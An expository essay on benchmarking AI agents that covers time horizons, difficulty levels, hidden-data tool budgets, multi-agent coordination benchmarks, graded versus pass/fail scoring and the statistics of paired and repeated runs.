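Numbers of workers and steps can't be compared across different kinds of work. METR solves this by measuring difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for a task. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same kind of measure as the 26 workers above.

In METR's original results, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and still showed exponential improvement in some abilities.

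A ten-hour horizon, for example, wouldn't mean that a model can do half of everything a person could do in ten hours. Newsroom America notes that METR also tried tasks that need judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check.

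The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. An evaluator with a generator can avoid this problem by drawing new instances from the same distribution, but only for that one type of problem.

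Many users need an agent that succeeds far more than half the time. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The estimate would also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. An agent with a half-success length of 69 steps would reach 99% success only on one-step tasks if its risk of error were the same at every step, but on tasks of about 12 steps if its results followed the S-shaped curve from the assignment example. We can't tell which figure is right from results near the half-success point.

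### The ceiling at the optimum

When the optimum is known, no agent can score above 1, so if two agents always find the optimal assignment for 20 workers, the evaluator needs larger instances to tell them apart. Partial credit doesn't help, because both agents already score 1. The open problems in ALE-Bench don't have this ceiling.

Harder instances temporarily remove the ceiling on scores. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 82% of 20-step tasks, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 98%. On 693-step tasks, the first agent almost never succeeds, while the second succeeds half the time. A generator can produce these longer tasks immediately, whereas METR has to find or build each one and estimate how long it would take people. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to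 develop longer ones as models improved.

Once instances are too large for the evaluator's solver to prove the optimum, the evaluator has to use planted solutions or proven bounds instead.

### Checking the levels

Before relying on the levels, an evaluator should run a few agents of different strengths on some instances of each. Pass rates should fall as the difficulty parameter rises, apart from random variation. If they don't, the setting may have no effect. In Reasoning Gym, for example, the easy and hard settings are identical for the task of splitting a string into palindromes. The evaluator should also change one parameter at a time. The hard setting for graph colouring allows more points but also a fourth colour, which can make a graph easier to colour.

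Graded scores need a separate check, because some of them rise with problem size. The score on the RLVE sorting task is the share of numbers in the right place, raised to the tenth power. One wrong number gives a score of 0.60 on a list of 20 but 0.90 on a list of 100. An agent that made one mistake on every list would therefore seem to improve as the lists got longer.

The exact solver must finish on every instance at the hardest level. If the evaluator discards instances on which the solver runs out of time, the remaining ones will be easier than the level is meant to be. Recording the solver's effort is useful, and AlgoWorlds uses it to define its workload levels, but the evaluator should compare it with agents' results before using it to measure how hard the instances are for agents.

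A falling pass rate can also have causes other than harder reasoning. In the NPPC task of finding a short string that contains many others, the hardest prompts have more than 50,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved over half of them, while every other model solved less than 20%, and Yang and colleagues attribute its lead to its handling of long inputs. Some models also made more formatting errors on harder levels, and one often reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, which led to a dispute about whether models had failed to reason or had run out of space. The evaluator should therefore count timeouts, cut-off answers and formatting errors separately at each level.

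The wording of a problem can also affect how a model solves it. Hazra and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 searched less systematically when they presented a formula as a restaurant order. Reasoning Gym, however, treats variable names and problem framing as changes of style that don't affect difficulty. Running the same instances in two wordings would show whether the difficulty levels hold for both.

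## Stopping the agent from simply running the known algorithm

An agent that can run Python can solve the three-worker problem with one call to SciPy's routine, and thirty workers take it no more effort. The evaluator can prove the optimum because a good algorithm exists, and that algorithm is often in textbooks, free software and the text that language models learn from. If the agent recalls the algorithm and runs it, its score shows only that it recognized the problem and copied the data correctly. That is a useful skill, but any competent agent will then reach the optimum and score 1, so the graded score can't separate them.

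Larger instances can make the optimum too hard to prove, but they are a weak defence because a graded score also rewards answers that are close to it. Helsgaun used a tour-finding program to come within 0.09% of the shortest tour of the Korean bars in an hour, and an agent that ran the same program would score about 0.999.

Evaluators have five other options, each of which changes what the score measures. They can take away the agent's ability to run code, disguise the problem, make the data available only through tools, split the data among several agents, or ask for a faster program instead of an answer.

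### Removing code, disguising the problem and scoring speed

Xu and colleagues gave the agents in AlgoWorlds neither a code tool nor a solver, so the agents had to work through each problem in their own text. The exact algorithms used to find the optima needed between 35,646 and about 54 million basic operations per instance. Most of the models could write up to 131,072 tokens per reply, which is fewer than four tokens per operation for even the smallest calculation. An agent therefore can't write out every step of the algorithm in one reply and has to find a shorter way.

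Sometimes the agent can simply run the known algorithm. In the Basket Assembly family, the agent buys tickets that together cover every item on a list exactly once. Four of the seven models found the cheapest set of tickets in every run, including on instances where the exact algorithm needed over 30 million operations.

Many agents have a code tool when people use them, so a test without one may be a poor guide to their everyday performance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a code tool or a solver might raise the scores.

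Disguising a problem can mean rewording it, as when Hazra and colleagues presented logic formulas as restaurant orders. A capable agent may still recognize the problem, and a longer story creates more chances for ambiguity. Changing the rules is a stronger disguise, because the standard algorithm then gives a wrong answer. In the Transit Routing family of AlgoWorlds, the agent chooses one leg for each stage of a journey. Each leg has a travel time and a code number, and the code numbers of the chosen legs must add up to a total with a particular remainder. Suppose there are two stages and the total must be divisible by 3:

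| Leg | Stage | Minutes | Code number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary route planner would choose A and C, which take 7 minutes, but that route is invalid because their code numbers add up to 2. The only valid route is B and C, which takes 9 minutes. The real instances have more stages and add a penalty for changing lines. After each stage, Xu and colleagues keep the route with the lowest total for every combination of remainder and last line, since nothing else about the route so far affects later choices.

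An agent with a code tool could work this out too, so the extra rule tests whether it can both recall an algorithm and adapt it. The rule also requires the evaluator to write a new exact algorithm and check that it is correct. AlgoWorlds has no version with the familiar rules, so its results can't show how much the extra rule affects scores.

AlgoTune, a benchmark from 2025, gives the agent a working program for a numerical or algorithmic problem, and the agent has to write a faster one that still gives valid answers. The score is the original program's runtime divided by the new one's, so an agent that only reruns the known algorithm it was given gets 1. As with query-optimize, the optimum is unknown, so the score measures only improvement over a reference. The score can also depend on the machine that runs the programs. An agent can still do well by recalling a faster published method.

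### AlgoWorlds: a hidden instance behind priced tools

Hiding the data forces the agent to find out what the instance is before solving it. AlgoWorlds has 120 hidden instances, twelve from each of its ten families. In one instance of the Fleet Dispatch family, the agent must assign 14 jobs to five vehicles at the lowest total cost. Each vehicle has limited capacity and a fixed cost that applies if it is used, in addition to the cost of each job. For one vehicle, the fixed cost is 20 times the cost of one of its jobs, so giving every job to the vehicle that does it most cheaply can cost much more than the best assignment.

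The agent starts with the names of the jobs and vehicles but none of these numbers. It has a budget of 97 units to spend on tools:

| Tool | What the agent learns | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet policy | The capacity of every vehicle | 2 |
| One job | Its size and the vehicles that can do it | 1 |
| One vehicle's contract | The fixed cost of using it | 4 |
| One vehicle's routes | The cost of each job it could do | 3 |
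| Two or three jobs in a row | Their sizes, possible vehicles and costs | 14 |
| Test of a complete plan (once only) | Whether it is feasible, and its total cost | 5 |
| Final submission | Nothing, and the run ends | 0 |

An agent can learn everything it needs with 51 units by reading the policy, all 14 jobs, all five contracts and all five lists of routes (2 + 14 + 20 + 15). If it reads the jobs in groups instead, it uses 92. Making every possible request would take 401, so the agent has to choose which requests to make. Xu and colleagues confirmed that each task has ways to get complete information within the budget. They also tested 1,464 individual tool replies and found that none was enough by itself to determine the optimum.

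Each instance comes with two versions of the tools. In the direct version, one record gives the cost of a job for a particular vehicle. In the mediated version, one record links the vehicle to a shift and another links the shift to the job and its cost, so the agent has to join them. All seven models did better with the direct version, by 0.6 to 6.4 percentage points, but the difference was clearly larger than chance only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

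The two exact solvers work differently. For Fleet Dispatch, the first tracks the load on each vehicle and the second tracks the capacity left. Both found the same best decision and cost for all 120 instances. The four workload levels group instances by how many operations the first solver took, from roughly 33,000 to 131,000 in the easiest level to 17 to 67 million in the hardest.

### What the graded score adds

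Each model attempted all 240 tasks three times. The table shows how often Xu and colleagues found each model's decisions feasible, how often they found them optimal, and the model's graded score, where 100 is the optimum and 0 is the preset mediocre answer. The last column is the average graded score of the answers that were feasible but not optimal, calculated from the other three columns.

| Model | Feasible (%) | Optimal (%) | Graded score | Graded score of the near misses |
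|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 38.2 | 75.0 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3 | 38.6 | 73.1 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1 | 32.4 | 67.2 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.8 | 26.4 | 54.1 | 45 |
| GLM 5.2 | 64.6 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 16.1 | 28.5 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.9 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 24 |

Terra and GLM look almost equal if only optimal answers count, but their graded scores are 18.6 points apart. Much of that gap comes from GLM giving feasible answers less often and has little to do with partial credit. In an average trial, GLM submitted no decision on about 59 of the 240 tasks. It reached the limit of 255 tool calls on almost as many tasks, which probably explains most of the missing answers. If GLM had given feasible answers as often as Terra, and their average quality had stayed the same, its graded score would have been about 48. That accounts for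 about two thirds of the gap, and an evaluator could have seen that part from the feasibility rates alone.

In the remaining third, GLM usually missed the optimum by more than Terra did, and its near misses earned 27 on average, compared with 45 for Terra. Neither pass/fail measure captures this difference. Terra is the better choice for someone who can use a good plan that isn't optimal, though there is little reason to prefer either model if the plan must be optimal.

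The graded score also shows the effect of difficulty more clearly:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra, optimal (%) | 27.2 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Terra, graded score | 68.4 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 39.8 |
| Sol, optimal (%) | 42.2 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Sol, graded score | 87.8 | 81.3 | 69.2 | 61.7 |

Terra's rate of optimal answers barely changes from the easiest level to the hardest, while its graded score falls by over 40%. Three families, Basket Assembly, Station Siting and Fleet Dispatch, produced 92% of its optimal answers. The results suggest that the rate held steady because it had almost no room to fall in six other families, where Terra found the optimum at most 1.4% of the time. Its graded scores in those six ranged from 21 to 93, so they could fall much further.

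The preset answers could explain part of the fall. If they are closer to the optimum on harder instances, an error of the same size loses more credit there. Preset answers that are far from the optimum would also raise the scores for a whole family. In Sequential Matching, for example, Opus averaged 95.6 without ever finding the optimum. We can't tell whether its answers were excellent or merely acceptable without knowing how bad the preset answer was. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem, because every model is scored against the same preset answers.

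The difference between Terra and GLM is about 1.8 times its standard error for optimal answers and 9.8 times for graded scores, so only the graded scores clearly separate the two models. These standard errors account for variation between repeated trials but not for the choice of instances. For Opus, however, the graded score was less stable than the rate of optimal answers. Its standard deviation across trials was 11.8 points, or 16% of its average, compared with 12% for the rate of optimal answers. This variation is too large to tell whether Opus or Sol is better by either measure.

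The tests date from August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the table is better evidence about the two kinds of score than about what the best agents can now do.

### Finding out where a run went wrong

A low score doesn't show whether an agent failed to gather the data or failed to use it. AlgoWorlds records every tool reply, so Xu and colleagues could check whether the agent had received enough information to reconstruct the whole instance. Sol had received enough in about 90% of its runs. Of those, 41.6% ended with the optimum, 56.3% with a feasible but worse decision, and 2.1% with no valid decision. Xu and colleagues conclude that gathering information is only part of the difficulty.

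This is probably right, but the overall figures are easy to misread. Opus found the optimum in about 37% of the runs where it had complete information and in about 47% of the runs where it didn't. Missing data can't have helped it, so the more likely explanation is that some families are easy enough to solve without reading everything. In Basket Assembly, for example, Opus always found the optimum, although on average it had gathered only about 90% of the data needed to reconstruct the instance.

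Comparing models within one family of problems gives better evidence. In Authorization Planning, Qwen and DeepSeek gathered over 99% of the necessary information but had graded scores of 0 and 4.2, while Sol gathered all of it and scored 75.6. The small difference in information can hardly explain the gap in scores, so Qwen and DeepSeek must have failed mainly at using what they had. They may have misread the replies, lost track of them or reasoned badly, but the record of replies doesn't show which.

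### Splitting the data among several agents

Splitting the data among agents can make a simple problem, such as finding the largest number in a list, impossible for one agent to solve alone. But the agents can undo the split by sending all their data to one agent. Liu and colleagues saw this in Silo-Bench when 20 agents had to find a maximum and sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0. If Agent 0 could also run code, it could run the known algorithm, so an evaluator who splits the data still has to stop the agents from running code or limit their messages.

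*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) limits communication by placing 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each can write only to its neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds. The five tasks are standard problems in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers can work together. In one, the agents elect a single leader, and in another they divide into groups so that no two neighbours share a group. An agent may well remember a published algorithm for such a problem, but the algorithm works only if the other agents follow it too.

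Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the instances, the most of the ten models in the main comparison. It solved 99% of the consensus tasks, in which all the agents must name the same value, 0 or 1. That result is weak evidence of teamwork, because copies of one model that all choose 1 by default would succeed without exchanging any messages. Leader election is harder to pass by default, but agents can still succeed by chance. If each of 16 agents claimed leadership with probability 1/16, exactly one would claim it 38% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in only 19% of its elections, in networks of 4 to 16 agents.

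Grötschla and colleagues scored each instance as solved or not, so in the grouping task, a network of 16 agents with a single clash between neighbours gets the same score as one where most neighbours clash. An evaluator could easily add a graded score by measuring the share of neighbouring pairs without a clash. The evaluator would again have to report the score from random choices, since most pairs would avoid a clash by luck if there were many groups.

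Silo-Bench does have a partial score. Each of its 30 tasks splits the data among 2 to 100 agents. The tasks fall into three levels by how much communication they need. On the easiest level, one agent can collect a short summary from each of the others, as in finding a maximum. On the middle level, agents mainly need data from their neighbours, as in computing a running total. On the hardest level, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting. Liu and colleagues tested three open models in 1,620 runs, using three ways for agents to exchange information.

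On the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62.0% and a partial score of 88.0%. The success rate is the share of agents that submitted exactly the right answer, and the partial score on this level is the share that came within a set tolerance of it. The gap of 26 percentage points is therefore the share of agents whose answers were close but wrong. Liu and colleagues read the gap as further evidence that the agents held nearly all the data but failed to combine it. The scores don't support that conclusion, because an answer can be close for other reasons.

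Suppose 100 agents have to find the average of all their numbers. An agent that receives data from only 90 of them will probably get very close. An agent that receives all the data but makes a small mistake in the last addition will also get very close. Liu and colleagues give a real example of the second failure, in which the agents submitted 619 instead of 620. An agent with either failure would raise the partial score by the same amount, so the score can't be used to tell which failure is more common.

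The logs are better evidence, and they show that agents answered too early more often than they combined the data incorrectly. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had enough information, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 90, the agents submitted different answers. In 86, an agent had all the data but computed the wrong result. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

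The size of the gap is uncertain too. DeepSeek's partial scores average about 59% across the three levels but about 47% across the three ways of communicating, although both averages should cover the same runs. Its success rates average about 36% or 37% either way, so only the partial scores are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

### Comparing a team with a single agent

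Liu and colleagues gave a single GPT-OSS-120B agent all the data, which shows how much of a team's failure comes from working as a team. The total amount of data grows with the number of agents, so the single agent's task also becomes harder when it is compared with larger teams.

| Shares of data | Easiest level: one agent | Easiest level: team | Hardest level: one agent | Hardest level: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
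| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

On the hardest level with two shares, a single agent with all the data succeeds 80% of the time, and a team with the data split between its members succeeds 41% of the time. With 100 shares, the rates are 10% and 0%. Liu and colleagues report the last case as a coordination cost of 100%, because the team lost all of the single agent's success. The ratio is correct, but splitting the data accounts for only 10 of the 100 percentage points lost. To study teamwork, an evaluator should choose tasks that one agent can nearly always solve with complete data.

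Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this with mazes on a 6 × 6 grid, which most of their 32 models could at least partly solve alone. They tested each model with a complete map, and also with two copies that had different cells hidden but together showed the whole maze. In a third test, they gave one copy each to two instances of the same model, which had to talk to each other and agree on every move. A drop in score between the first two tests shows difficulty in merging the maps. A further drop in the third shows difficulty in working with a partner, since the two agents together have the same information as the single agent in the second test.

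A pair's score is the share of the distance to the goal that it had covered by its last valid position, and is negative if the pair ended up farther away than it started. If the shortest route has 8 steps, a pair that stops 2 steps from the goal scores 0.75 and a pair that ends up 10 steps away scores −0.25. The agents could describe their moves however they liked. A language model extracted the agreed moves from the conversation, and a program checked them under many coordinate systems and used the most favourable result, so unusual notation rarely lowered a pair's score.

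About half of the models solved nearly all the mazes with a complete map. About a third did clearly worse with two partial maps, and virtually all did worse with a partner than alone. The distance score measures how far the pairs got, but Davidson and colleagues had to read the conversations to find out what stopped them. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates in opposite orders, so (1,2) meant different cells to each. They didn't notice at first because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order.

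The results also depended on which model wrote the first message. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a further experiment, a weak model replaced o3 after the first message, and that message alone substantially improved the results. Because o3 had seen only half of the map, it couldn't have revealed the route. Its message set out a clear coordinate system, which suggests that the weak models' main problem was agreeing on one.

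### Whether newer models still lose by working together

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, made the same comparison on a wider set of 32 tasks that a single agent should find easy, including path-finding, questions about relationships and puzzles with constraints. A program computed each correct answer and gave partial credit from 0 to 1. All 11 models scored lower in pairs than alone, and they lost most on spatial tasks. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score, and the loss shrank steadily as the models became more capable. Models stronger than those tested might therefore lose less.

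To find the cause, Sun and colleagues had a language model check each conversation for four behaviors: whether the agents based their claims on the data, asked each other for missing facts, and combined both sets of data before answering, and whether the second agent reworked the proposed answer. Successful pairs did each of these more often than unsuccessful ones. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers then added an instruction for each behavior to the prompt. Together, the instructions recovered about 38% of the lost score (95% confidence interval: 24% to 52%).

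Removing one instruction at a time showed that the causes differed between tasks. Removing the instruction to rework the answer lowered the recovery on spatial tasks from 27% to 2%. Removing the instruction to make only claims based on the data lowered it from 41% to about zero on questions about relationships. The confidence intervals are wide, especially for the second result, so the order of importance is uncertain. But changing one instruction and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence about the cause than a gap between two scores like the one in Silo-Bench.

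Sun and colleagues found no general advantage in letting the stronger model go first. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.71 when GPT-5 went first and 0.76 when it went second. For the two other mixed pairs, the order changed the score by 0.01 or less. The effect of the first message in the maze study may depend on the task, since those agents had to agree on coordinates before doing anything else.

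In October 2026, Shi, Hussing and colleagues returned to the mazes in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, testing four models, including the newer GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano solved over 85% of the mazes when it worked alone with a complete map, but almost none when it worked with a copy of itself and the two exchanged their full responses. The collaboration gap therefore remains very large for at least one recent small model.

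Shi and colleagues also tried much shorter messages, in which each agent reported only how likely it thought each possible next move was to be correct. Sending these raw probabilities often worked no better than naming a move. They then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities, so that, for example, moves given a 70% probability would be right about 70% of the time. After four rounds of messages, the corrected probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate.

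Part of this improvement came from the maze design. Every maze ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano did about as well with a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right as it did with the trained correction. Only GPT-5 gained slightly more from the trained correction. An evaluator can remove this directional clue by choosing the start and goal at random.

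Shi and colleagues report success rates but no distance score. A success rate near zero could mean that pairs got stuck at the start or that they took one wrong turn near the goal. The score that Davidson and colleagues used on the same kind of maze would have distinguished the two.

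## Comparing agents and reporting the results

In the AlgoWorlds results, graded scores clearly separated two models that found the optimum almost equally often. Two studies from 2026, one on software agents and one on robots, tested more directly whether grading helps. Both gave the same runs graded and pass/fail scores.

### Software agents scored both ways

Dong and colleagues rescored published runs and counted how many tiers each score produced among a benchmark's ten best agents. A tier is a group of agents they couldn't tell apart using the benchmark. They went down the ranking from the top and added each agent to the current tier unless it was significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it became the leader of a new tier.

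This procedure makes many comparisons, and an agent may lead partly by luck. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the agents' names within each task, as if all the agents were equally good, and record the largest difference between any two agents each time. They count a difference in the actual results only if shuffling rarely produces one as large. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this method found a false difference 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a more common correction.

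On ALE-Bench, the set of programming contests with no known optimum, the contest score split the top ten models into three tiers. When the researchers instead counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten all fell into one tier. Across all 145 models, 47.8% of runs beat the median human, and pass/fail scoring gives these runs the same score regardless of their margin. The third tier is uncertain because there are only 40 problems, but when the researchers randomly redrew the set of problems, the graded score still gave at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while pass/fail scoring always gave one.

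They repeated the exercise on four other benchmarks, including MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and counts winning a medal as a pass. The reference is the median human on ALE-Bench, an expert's code on SWE-fficiency and a gold medal on MLE-bench. SWE-fficiency had results for only seven models.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers by pass/fail | Tiers with partial credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit beyond the reference too |
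|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | no data |

Partial credit up to the reference did not help on ALE-Bench, because the leading models nearly always beat the median human, so they scored 1 with or without it. Scoring runs below the reference as failures and grading only those above it restored all three tiers. On SWE-fficiency, where most runs fell short of the expert, partial credit below the reference helped most.

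On MLE-bench, graded scores ranked the agents less clearly than medals did. The researchers used an index that is near 0 when the top five agents are clearly separate and near 1 when chance could explain their differences. The index was 0.10 for medals and 0.73 for the full graded score. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the Kaggle measures, which produce a few extreme values that outweigh the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score capped at the reference has no extreme values and still did worse than medals, with an index of 0.52.

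How useful graded scores are depends mostly on where the leading agents' results fall relative to the pass mark. If nearly all of them are above it, the evaluator needs to give more credit for better passing results. If most are below it, partial credit is more useful. If the pass mark already separates the agents well, grading adds little information and may only add noise.

If passing means finding a known optimum, no result can beat the pass mark, so a graded score can help only by giving partial credit to attempts that fail, as it did on AlgoWorlds. If the pass mark is easier, such as a solution within 10% of the optimum, the evaluator can also give credit for results between the pass mark and the optimum, as on ALE-Bench.

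Raising the pass mark is a poor substitute for graded scoring. When Dong and colleagues required ALE-Bench agents to match the contest winner, the top ten models released since the start of 2026 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. Using six pass marks per problem separated the earlier models into two tiers and the later ones into three, as did their logarithmic score. This fits Altman and Royston's advice that using a handful of groups preserves most of the information.

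The researchers also reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then discard it. Four models attempted each task three times. Pass/fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three passed a portfolio-optimization task on every run, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, however, grading separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that difference disappeared when the researchers compared passing runs alone.

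### Robots scored both ways

*Beyond Binary Success* compares four policies (programs that control a robot) in trials on real robots. Each trial had both a pass/fail result and a progress score between 0 and 1. With progress scores, the researchers needed 1,419 trials to separate all four policies. With pass/fail results, they used 560 more trials and two of the policies were still tied.

The two figures come from different statistical tests, because the best test for pass/fail results doesn't work on progress scores. The pass/fail test was the most efficient one available, so the choice of test is unlikely to explain the saving.

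Both tests let the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For progress scores, the evidence starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, and the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and declare the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy always scored 0.9, the old one always scored 0.5 and *ξ* stayed at 0.5, each pair would multiply the evidence by 1.2, and it would pass 20 after 17 pairs.

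The reduction in trials from using progress scores varied widely across a second set of ten tasks. On a simulated task with fruit, settling the comparison took 10 trials per policy with progress scores and 40 with pass/fail results. When real robots set up breakfast, it took 12 with progress scores and 15 with pass/fail results. On two tasks, neither kind of score settled the comparison within the limit.

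Part of the reason for the saving also applies to software agents. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a higher variance than a pass/fail score with the same average, because *x*² is never greater than *x* in that range. But lower variance helps only if the agents' averages remain as far apart. For the robots, the gaps were often wider with progress scores. For example, the weakest policy trailed the best by over 30 percentage points on progress and by about 20 on success. MLE-bench shows that graded scores don't always help in this way, so the same 28% saving can't be assumed elsewhere.

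Testing conditions differ too, because nobody can reset a robot's surroundings exactly, whereas a generator can give every software agent an identical instance. The stopping rule also requires trials to be independent draws from the same mix of conditions. An evaluator who ran the easy instances first could stop before reaching the hard ones, so the order should be random.

### Giving every agent the same instances

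Instances differ in difficulty, often by more than the agents differ in ability. If all the agents attempt the same instances, an evaluator can subtract one agent's score from another's on each instance and analyse the differences. Here are made-up graded scores for two agents:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
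| Second agent | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Difference | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If the agents had earned these scores on different instances, the standard error of the 0.06 difference would be 0.20, because the scores vary widely across instances. The paired differences vary much less, so the standard error of their mean is only 0.024, but five instances are still too few for a firm conclusion.

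*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares three agents, but some of them had no grade for some tasks. Reviewers accepted 21.4% of the work from one agent and 9.5% from each of the other two. On the 70 tasks graded for all three, however, each agent succeeded where another failed about as often as the reverse. Much of the first agent's apparent lead therefore seems to come from tasks that were not graded for all three.

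*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a paired t-test for numerical scores if the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and McNemar's test for pass/fail results. McNemar's test uses only the instances that one agent passed and the other failed. If the first agent alone passed *b* instances and the second alone passed *c*, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when |*b* − *c*| is greater than about 1.96√(*b* + *c*). Graded scores with many zeros don't follow a bell curve, so with few instances, an evaluator should replace the t-test with a test that repeatedly swaps the two agents' scores at random within each instance and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears.

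A small pilot shows how many instances the full comparison needs. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of *σ* and the smallest difference worth detecting is *d*, the comparison needs about (2.8*σ*/*d*)² instances for an 80% chance of detecting it. With *σ* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.05, that is 282 instances.

### Repeated runs

An agent can get different results when it attempts the same instance again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For a single configuration, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Pass rates still varied when they set the models to always choose the most likely next token, because small numerical differences in the software changed the output. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

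The spread between repeated runs is not a complete error bar, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains. An agent that always gave the same answers would have no spread at all, but its score would still depend on which instances the evaluator happened to choose. For *N* instances with *K* runs each, the variance of the average paired difference is

*V*_instance/*N* + *V*_run/(*NK*)

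where *V*_instance is the variance between instances and *V*_run is the variance between runs on one instance. Repeating runs reduces only the second term. Suppose *V*_instance is 0.04 and *V*_run is 0.06, and the evaluator can afford 200 runs per agent. Five runs on each of 40 instances give a standard error of 0.036, while one run on each of 200 instances gives 0.022.

Even so, repeats are better when new instances are hard to produce, for example because proving each optimum takes weeks, and they are essential for measuring consistency. They can also be very effective on an existing benchmark that nobody can extend. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator runs each model once and ignores the pairing. Using the pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and also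 averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Graded scores still vary between runs when an agent fails outright on some of them. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a coding benchmark that combines a pass/fail check with other measures of quality. In five repeats with one model, 16 of 32 scenarios passed the check in some runs and failed it in others, and the check accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the combined score. Scoring infeasible answers as 0 could have a similar effect, so an evaluator should record which instances get feasible answers in some runs and infeasible answers in others.

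### Related instances and multiple comparisons

Ordinary standard errors are valid only if the instances are independent. But an agent that handles one vehicle-dispatch problem in AlgoWorlds well will probably handle the others well too. If the differences between two agents' scores have a correlation of *ρ* within families of *m* instances, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be for independent instances. In AlgoWorlds, *m* is 12, so if *ρ* were 0.3, the variance would be 4.3 times as large, and the 120 instances would provide only as much information as about 28 independent ones.

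Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from the data. The correction can change conclusions. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. Four of the nine pairs were too close to separate reliably, and clustering the questions by subject raised that to six.

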